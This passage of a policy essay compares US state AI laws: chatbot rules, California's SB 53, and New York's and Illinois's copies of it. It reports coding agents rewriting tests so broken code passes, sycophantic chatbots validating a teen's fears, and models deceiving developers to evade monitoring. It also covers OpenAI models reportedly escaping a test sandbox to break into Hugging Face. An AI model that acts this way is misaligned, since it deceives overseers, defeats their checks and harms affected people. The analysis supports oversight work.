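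Some harmful conversations happen because a chatbot does what its developer intended, not because it is misaligned. A company might, for example, program its chatbot to send "I miss you" to people who haven't logged in for a while. Social media law suits such cases because it treats the harm as the result of a company's design choice. Attorneys general from 42 states took the same view of sycophancy in a letter to AI developers, calling it a "dark pattern", a consumer law term for manipulative design. But sycophancy is a learned habit, and a company can't switch it off the way it can switch off notifications. The company has to test for it, retrain the model or filter its answers, and then check whether that worked.

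Adam's Law allows for this by requiring "reasonable measures" and an assessment before release, but its wording is narrower than the problem. A June 2026 draft targeted "excessively sycophantic" answers and defined sycophancy as validating what a user wants with the purpose or effect of increasing engagement. The final text refers only to "excessive praise or flattery". If a 15-year-old says her classmates are plotting against her and the chatbot calmly agrees, its answer is sycophantic but contains no praise. New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither term.

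### Coding agents and unreleased models

When a coding agent rewrites software tests so that a broken program passes, the cause may be much the same as with flattery, if training rewarded results that looked good. But SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as productivity, internal research or technical assistance. New York's second law exempts technical assistants sold to the public only if they can't discuss anything else, so it might cover a general-purpose coding agent that a 16-year-old uses at home. Even then, it would restrict how the agent talks to him and what it does with his personal information, but wouldn't stop it from breaking into someone else's computer.

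The laws also don't cover a model that only its developer's staff use. They apply to companies that offer a chatbot to users, and Adam's Law excludes chatbots offered only to a company's own personnel. It requires a risk assessment only before public release, which is too late to address risks from internal use.

These laws could still have indirect benefits, because one model often powers both a companion chatbot and a coding tool. If a company complied with Adam's Law by retraining that model to be less eager to please, its coding tool might become more honest too. But the company could also comply without changing the model, by filtering the answers on children's accounts or barring children from the chatbot.

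## California's SB 53, a law written for frontier risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers a developer from the day it starts training a large enough model, much earlier than the companion chatbot laws, which cover companies that offer a chatbot to users. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute specifically about frontier AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, which is close to the danger that all 18 state committee reports left out. But before the act passed, legislators removed most of the provisions that would have let the state check a developer's work.

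### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Wiener's first frontier bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write safety protocols, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

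The attorney general could also hold developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. A developer that spent $100 million on that computing power could be fined up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that.

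Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on stronger evidence. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models.

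After the group reported in June 2025, Wiener drew on its recommendations to expand SB 53, a smaller bill already before the legislature, into a transparency bill. His office announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The September amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill became weaker after tech industry lobbying.

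| Feature | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost, and operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue |
| What event triggers it | Training, release or a safety incident | Training, release, internal use or a critical safety incident |
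| Whether it acts before or after harm | Before (protocols, tests, a bar on risky releases) and after (liability) | Mostly before (a published safety framework and risk assessments), with incident reports afterwards |
| What information it produces | Audits, safety records and incident reports within 72 hours | Public frameworks and release reports, confidential summaries on internal use, and incident reports within 15 days |
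| What it can order | Fines tied to training cost, damages and court orders | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

### Which developers the act covers

The enacted text of *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

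Suppose a company called Larkspur trains a model with 400 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, on 37.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3.75 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

That is just under the threshold. Larkspur then spends another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good results on tasks. The act counts this training too, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and Larkspur has a frontier model. If Larkspur planned the second stage all along, it was a frontier developer from the first day, because the definition includes computing power that a developer intends to use.

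Larkspur had revenue of $300 million last year, so it is not a large frontier developer. When it releases the model, it has to publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses. It also has to report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. If a company with revenue of $900 million controls Larkspur, their revenues count together and Larkspur has to meet the full set of duties.

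Suppose a start-up downloads Larkspur's model and uses 10²⁴ operations to train away its refusals to help with weapons. The start-up is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition seems to require the developer itself to use the threshold amount of computing power. The altered model could be more dangerous than the original, but the start-up would have no duties under the act.

### Catastrophic risks and critical incidents

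A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
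- evade the control of its developer or user.

This covers both parts of frontier risk, since help with weapons is a dangerous capability and evading control is usually a sign of misalignment. However, the wording on cyberattacks leaves a gap. If a criminal gang directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack may not count because humans are overseeing the model, even though its capability is just as dangerous. The act also excludes information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

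The duty to report depends on a separate list of four "critical safety incidents":

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

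Only the last of these can occur without anyone being hurt or property being damaged. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model but nobody had yet been harmed, the theft would not be a critical safety incident.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the agency does not have to review what they send. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the agency must publish a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names.

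### Duties before an incident

The main duty of a large frontier developer is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including which capabilities it considers dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that commits in its framework to outside tests for biological risks breaks the law if it skips them, but one that says it relies on its own staff for those tests has probably complied.

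Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, which the deepfake and chatbot laws mostly ignore. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of its own staff using a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the emergency agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, so a company that does few assessments will not have much to report. The public will not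 see these summaries, because the September amendments made them confidential.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. One change removed contractors, who may include the outside experts a company hires to test a model. An engineer on an unrelated team who notices a danger has to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which covers violations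 of law and so may not protect reports of dangerous but legal decisions.

Only the attorney general can sue for the $1 million fine. The fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes more than $500 million a year, but business groups still called it excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The penalty clause mentions only *large* frontier developers. Larkspur, with $300 million in revenue, would have to report a loss of control that killed someone, but the clause provides no fine for failing to do so.

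### Where the template came from

SB 53's central idea came from the AI companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar documents. In these policies, a developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, commits to test for them and says which safeguards it will add if it finds them. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

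Senator Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that all developers compete on the same terms. According to the act's findings, safety frameworks are already an industry practice, but not every company reports enough. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and others already did. Without the law, firms would have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

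The legislature left out the strongest of the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but the developer doesn't have to promise to hold the model back. That commitment was therefore stricter than the act, though nobody could fine a company for breaking it.

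The working group supplied much of the rest, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The group compared AI with tobacco, whose makers hid what they knew about cancer, and concluded that governments need access to what developers know about their own products. It also warned that capable systems might learn to deceive people and get around oversight.

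The Assembly committee named SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report as inspirations for the bill, but not social media law. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's office, 2025) nevertheless described the act as "carefully designed to enhance online safety". That description would fit a law on children's feeds better than one about pathogens and escaped models.

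### A resemblance to AB 587

SB 53 does resemble one California social media law, AB 587. Passed in 2022, AB 587 required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and similar content. Both laws require firms above a revenue threshold to disclose their policies but let the firms decide what those policies are, and both allow the attorney general to sue firms that fail to disclose.

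AB 587 did not require a platform to follow the policies it posted. A platform could publish strict rules on harassment, enforce them lazily and still comply, as long as its reports were accurate. By contrast, a large AI developer that ignores its own framework violates SB 53. AB 587 was about how companies judged their users' speech, which is why an appeals court blocked part of it, while SB 53 is mostly about how companies test and secure their own products.

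The California Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 is a closer match. It predates Facebook, and it requires commercial websites to post a privacy policy and penalises them for breaking it. SB 53, AB 587 and the privacy act all sit in the same division of the state's Business and Professions Code, so SB 53's drafters could easily have had either earlier law in mind, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they did. Requiring a company to publish a policy is a standard way to regulate when legislators don't know what the policy should contain, and they could have chosen it for AI without looking at social media.

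### Computing power as a measure of risk

A computing threshold is a rough guide to danger. Newsom made that point against SB 1047, then signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The industry groups TechNet, CalChamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made the same objection to SB 53. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models had matched those of much bigger rivals, and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size. The law's revenue test does produce strange results, since two companies can train equally dangerous models and only the richer one needs a safety framework.

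The main argument for counting computing power is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Nobody can measure capabilities until there is a model to test, and by then the developer's staff may already be using it. The threshold also spares thousands of small firms paperwork on systems that could not plausibly help anyone build a weapon. Progress in AI has come mostly from using more computing power, so the largest models are a sensible place to look for new dangers.

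How long SB 53's computing threshold works depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread to models trained with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a capability halves every year, one that first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁶ two years later. Developers below the threshold could then offer it with no duties under SB 53. The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and lets its regulator consider other signs of risk, such as test results and the number of users.

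From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. It cannot make the changes itself, because the September amendments also removed a provision that let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that California's legislature is active enough to keep the act current, but argues that Congress could take years to make the same change. The threshold seems reasonable for deciding which companies should look for new dangers first, but it is a poor basis for assuming that other companies' models are safe.

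### Developers that write their own rules

A more serious weakness is that each company chooses the standard the state will hold it to. It is easier to catch a company violating a precise framework than a vague one, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer vagueness. Companies can also loosen their standards, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if certain dangers came close, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

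*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, gives the best defence of this approach. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while delay leaves people exposed to serious risks. Companies have most of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and makes them disclose evidence that later laws can use. Cuéllar, who helped to design the policy, co-wrote the report and has since joined Anthropic. The argument is still fair, because a detailed safety standard written in 2023 would probably have included little about swarms of autonomous agents.

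However, the argument depends on verification, and the legislature cut mandatory audits from the bill. The state therefore has to rely on whistleblowers, the companies' own reports and whatever the attorney general can find out. Singer and colleagues themselves say California needs stronger independent evaluation and better information on serious incidents. Wiener predicted that audit requirements could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

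Disclosure also doesn't stop a release. A developer can release a model on the same day it publishes a report describing a serious risk, provided that its own framework allows this. SB 53 gives no state official the authority to order a delay. Publication may still influence the decision, since a company that expects journalists, customers and rival laboratories to read its risk assessment has a reason to fix the worst problems first. That incentive is weaker for internal use, because only state officials see the summaries of those risk assessments.

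### The act's first year

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, of the emergency agency, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

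A spokesperson for the agency defended the narrow definitions, saying the act was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable as a general rule, because an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. But a state that wants early warning of catastrophes should probably hear about near misses too, and three of the four definitions require that harm has already happened. The act's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, so it does not cover OpenAI's evaluation, which was designed to measure hacking ability, although KQED reported that it did.

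Wiener told KQED that summer that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 was his own bill, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Even if it had covered the incident, it might not have prevented it, though its auditors might have examined OpenAI's test environment beforehand. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, publicly called for a stronger SB 53 after the attack. Other states had meanwhile started to copy SB 53, and New York and Illinois now have similar laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

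Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A few days earlier, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, had separately sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

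Both complaints rely on California's unfair competition law, which is decades old and covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta's also claims public nuisance, a much older doctrine that governments have used against river pollution and lead paint. If he wins on that claim, a court can order OpenAI to remove the hazard, whereas under SB 53 he can seek only a fine.

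## How New York, Illinois and other states reused California's law

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter frontier AI law. Governor Kathy Hochul then had most of its text replaced with California's. In 2026 Illinois combined California's wording with parts of New York's and added outside audits. All three laws describe the danger as a weapon, an attack or a model that escapes control. States can therefore also copy an approach designed for frontier risk, though New York and Illinois copied the gaps in California's law too.

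### What New York's legislature passed

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came from Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the computing cost more than $5 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report that compares frontier laws up to June 2026, suggests the distillation clause was a reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

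The act's most important rule barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human involvement. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban. New York's definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so a developer could not avoid the rule by keeping a dangerous model for internal use.

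Developers also had to report "safety incidents" within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. These included the theft of a model's weights and a model doing something no user had asked for, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also seek a court order. Earlier drafts, according to CSIS, had included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but the June text had neither.

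### What Hochul changed

New York governors sometimes sign a bill after legislators agree to amend it in the next session. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on 19 December 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so New York seems to have formally had the stricter law for eight days.

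The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the June text. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) notes that in many cases it "directly copies" California's law. The two laws have the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and the same list of ten matters that a safety framework must describe. Gluck's clause-by-clause *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten matters, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" them, which probably makes no practical difference.

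The RAISE Act no longer bans risky releases, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls perhaps the most significant change. Fines fell by 90%, and the penalty clause no longer mentions court orders, though Gluck's chart still lists them. Near misses no longer count as incidents, so the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

By adopting California's text, New York got a fuller description of misalignment but gave up its power to keep a misaligned model off the market. The June version required developers to consider whether a model could evade their control, but its definition of critical harm did not mention that. The amended definition of catastrophic risk does. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the June version did not require.

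MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that some of the legislature's own provisions survived, including the 72-hour deadline and an exemption for university research. The table shows the main remaining differences between California's law and those of the two states that followed it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
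|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Who receives the report | The emergency agency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
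| Statement of who owns the developer | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on serious safety risks | None in the act | As in California, with wider protection under general law |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Power to add duties by regulation | None | The new office can add reporting duties | None |

The new office's power to write rules may matter most. The office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it might restore the requirement to report some near misses without another vote in the legislature. It could not restore the ban on risky releases this way, because the power covers only information.

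### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) both report. Its sponsors could have chosen from several rival texts, because members of the Illinois General Assembly had already filed very different frontier bills:

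- The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) would have required yearly outside audits and a new risk assessment at least every 90 days. Representative Daniel Didech introduced it in February 2025, seven months before California had a frontier law.
- The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.
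- The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also by Didech, would have had frontier developers and large chatbot companies publish a "public safety and child protection plan". It combined the concerns of SB 53 with those of the companion chatbot laws.

The text that became law appears in a Senate amendment filed on 19 May (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Both chambers had passed it by 29 May, with broadly bipartisan sponsorship, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). That gave legislators only ten days to study a new kind of regulation, although the earlier bills had given them more than a year to get used to the subject.

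Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as modelled on those of California and New York, and the wording confirms this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Its section on ownership statements comes from New York's law and repeats a mistake in it. Both laws penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a statement, but neither defines that term, although both define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Like the typographical errors in Walker's fair trade laws, the shared mistake is evidence of copying.

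Copying also led Illinois to cover a danger that its officials had not raised. The state's AI committee was one of the 18 whose reports left out misalignment. But Illinois's 2026 act covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a phrase that also appears in New York's law. This is good evidence that a state that copies a law can adopt its way of framing AI risks along with its legal duties.

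States can also change a law by accident when they copy it. SB 53 counts the computing power that a developer *intends* to use. Illinois left out the part about intent, so a court might have to decide when the duties of a company like Larkspur begin.

The main addition is a requirement that large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

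The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's transparency section, including whether it followed its own safety framework. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company that promises little can pass. But an audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. California might learn of such a lapse only from a whistleblower.

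Illinois also protects more whistleblowers than California does. Its general whistleblower law covers any employee who tells the government, in good faith, about a specific and substantial danger to public safety, even if no law has been broken. Illinois would therefore protect an engineer on an unrelated team from retaliation, but California might not.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them. That seems right for the provisions the laws share. The stricter provisions will probably also become national standards, since a company that must report an incident to Illinois within 72 hours gains little from waiting another 12 days to tell California.

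### Bills in Massachusetts, Michigan and Utah

Massachusetts's S. 2630 is close to California's law, judging by CSIS's comparison. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same minimum of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and the same 15-day reporting deadline, and it leaves outside audits optional. (CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline too, but the enacted text says 72 hours.)

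Michigan's HB 4668 follows California's law less closely. A Republican introduced it before SB 53 became law, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named it, RAISE and SB 53 as the three most significant frontier bills of that summer. It would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous year. It could therefore cover a cheap but capable model, as the distillation clause that New York dropped could have. The bill requires outside audits but leaves developers to decide whether and how to report incidents, and its list of risks doesn't include loss of control.

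In June 2026, CSIS described both bills as at earlier stages and Michigan's as not close to approval. Phillips-Robins and Singer also mention a Utah bill that overlaps with SB 53. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute named California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier laws, so the other bills had apparently not passed by then. Three states in about nine months is a fast start, but far too few to show an S-curve.

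### Why the template spread

The best-documented influence is pressure from the technology industry. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the RAISE Act changed after this pressure conflicted with its sponsors' wish for stronger rules. A developer that already publishes a safety framework for California can post the same document for New York, so complying with a second copy of SB 53 takes very little extra work. A different law would take more, and the June version of the RAISE Act could have blocked a product. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI supported SB 315, although industry trade groups opposed it.

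Competition in Shipan and Volden's sense, which would mean that Hochul feared losing AI firms or investment to other states, is harder to find. That fear is plausible, but in her memorandum she complained about vagueness. Phillips-Robins and Singer guess that she probably saw California's approach as less likely to provoke an industry backlash.

She clearly had bargaining power, though, because she could veto the bill and its sponsors presumably preferred a weaker law to none. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and then signed SB 53, so in both states a governor was the main reason that the final law relied on disclosure. Studies of policy diffusion can miss a governor's influence because they usually record only when a state adopted a policy.

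The threat of federal preemption may also have encouraged the states to align, although its effect on Hochul is an inference. In December 2025, the month Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. A leaked draft had cited SB 53 as an example, but the published order did not. If New York had kept its stricter law, opponents of state regulation would have had a better case that companies faced a patchwork of conflicting rules.

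It didn't deter Illinois, where Pritzker said at the signing that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed special interests for the lack of a federal law. SB 315 itself preempts local rules by forbidding Illinois's local governments to regulate frontier models.

The lessons legislators took from SB 1047 were mostly political. The Carnegie Endowment says that several states moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the controversy over that bill. According to CSIS, none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement. New York's legislature seems to have learned less from the bill than the state's governor did, because it passed a ban on risky releases nine months after Governor Newsom vetoed a similar ban in California.

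Lawmakers learned from the veto which bills a governor would sign, but not which rules prevent harm. SB 53 had not taken effect when Hochul made her agreement in December. It had been in effect for less than three months when she signed the amendments, and less than five when Illinois passed its bill. Nobody could yet have judged whether the law worked. Even if New York had good reasons to want uniform rules, it was therefore emulating California, at least on safety, rather than learning from the law's results.

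Dunne (2026), of George Washington University, says the three laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set", in which California supplies transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. CSIS does report some coordination among key state legislators, and says that many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in several of the debates. For example, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the report behind SB 53 and helped lead a working group on Europe's code of practice for AI models.

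But New York's legislature wanted a much tougher law that would have overlapped with California's and conflicted with it in places. The two laws are compatible because Hochul insisted on it. Dunne's account is more convincing for Illinois, whose drafters could consult both earlier laws.

### Uniform rules or fifty experiments

Uniform rules let a developer spend its money on one good safety framework instead of several that differ in trivial ways, and the public can compare companies more easily when they all report on the same ten matters. Several states can also enforce the same promise, so a large developer that breaks its own framework could face a first fine of up to $1 million in each of three states. Repeat violations could cost $7 million in total, which is less than 1.4% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

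The drawback is that all three states' laws now have the same gaps. In August 2026 a California official said that the break-in by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. New York and Illinois had by then adopted the same four definitions of an incident. The June version of RAISE, which would have been in force by then, would probably have required a report, because it covered models that act without a user's request and serious failures of a developer's controls. Had New York kept that wider definition, California could have seen whether it produced useful warnings or trivial reports.

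The copied computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is another shared weakness. If it goes out of date, three legislatures will have to change it. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a definition can be too broad, which burdens fairly harmless models, or too narrow. Its author, Michelle Maldonado, sponsored the Virginia AI bill that Youngkin vetoed.

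Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models exceed the threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three, from xAI and OpenAI. The real number is surely higher, because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use. New York and Illinois partly address this problem. They require large developers to file a statement, and each state will publish a list of those that have filed, whereas California has no such list.

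CSIS is more optimistic and calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where modest bills survive and heavy ones fail, though it also calls the most widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator. Bills failed because governors and companies objected to them, before anyone could find out whether they would have made AI safer, so their failure is weak evidence about which measures improve safety.

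State experiments are also harder to evaluate for frontier AI than they were for smoking. Researchers could compare towns that banned smoking in restaurants with towns that didn't, because each town had its own restaurants. But the same few AI companies operate in every state. If Illinois's audits make OpenAI more careful, its models will become safer in Ohio too, and comparing the two states will show no difference. Researchers will have to compare companies' behaviour before and after the audits begin, which is weaker evidence because so much else in AI changes from year to year. But one state's law can protect people in all the others, so it can be worthwhile even if no other state copies it.

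Congress may reuse the template next. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also require developers to publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It would go further than the three states' laws by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

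## How courts and federal preemption sort state AI laws

Even if a state copies its AI law from an existing one, a federal court can strike it down or Congress can override it. Most of the laws that courts have blocked regulate what people see online, including some that California wrote for social media. The bills now before Congress would instead displace state laws on frontier AI and keep most state rules about children and deepfakes.

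### Section 230 and election deepfakes

Section 230, a 1996 statute, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It also bars claims under any state law that conflicts with that rule. A state can therefore prosecute the person who posts a fake video, but it usually can't penalise the website for hosting it.

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued over it, and X and other companies brought their own challenges. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the law, so he did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

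Section 230 would probably be little help to a company challenging SB 53. When a model breaks into a server, nobody has published anything, and a duty to publish a safety framework does not make a company liable for other people's content. Section 230 matters more for chatbot laws that let injured people sue. A company could argue that a chatbot's answers are information from others, because the model learned from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt. Those suing could reply that the model composes the answer itself. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court has not settled the question.

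### Three kinds of compelled or forbidden speech

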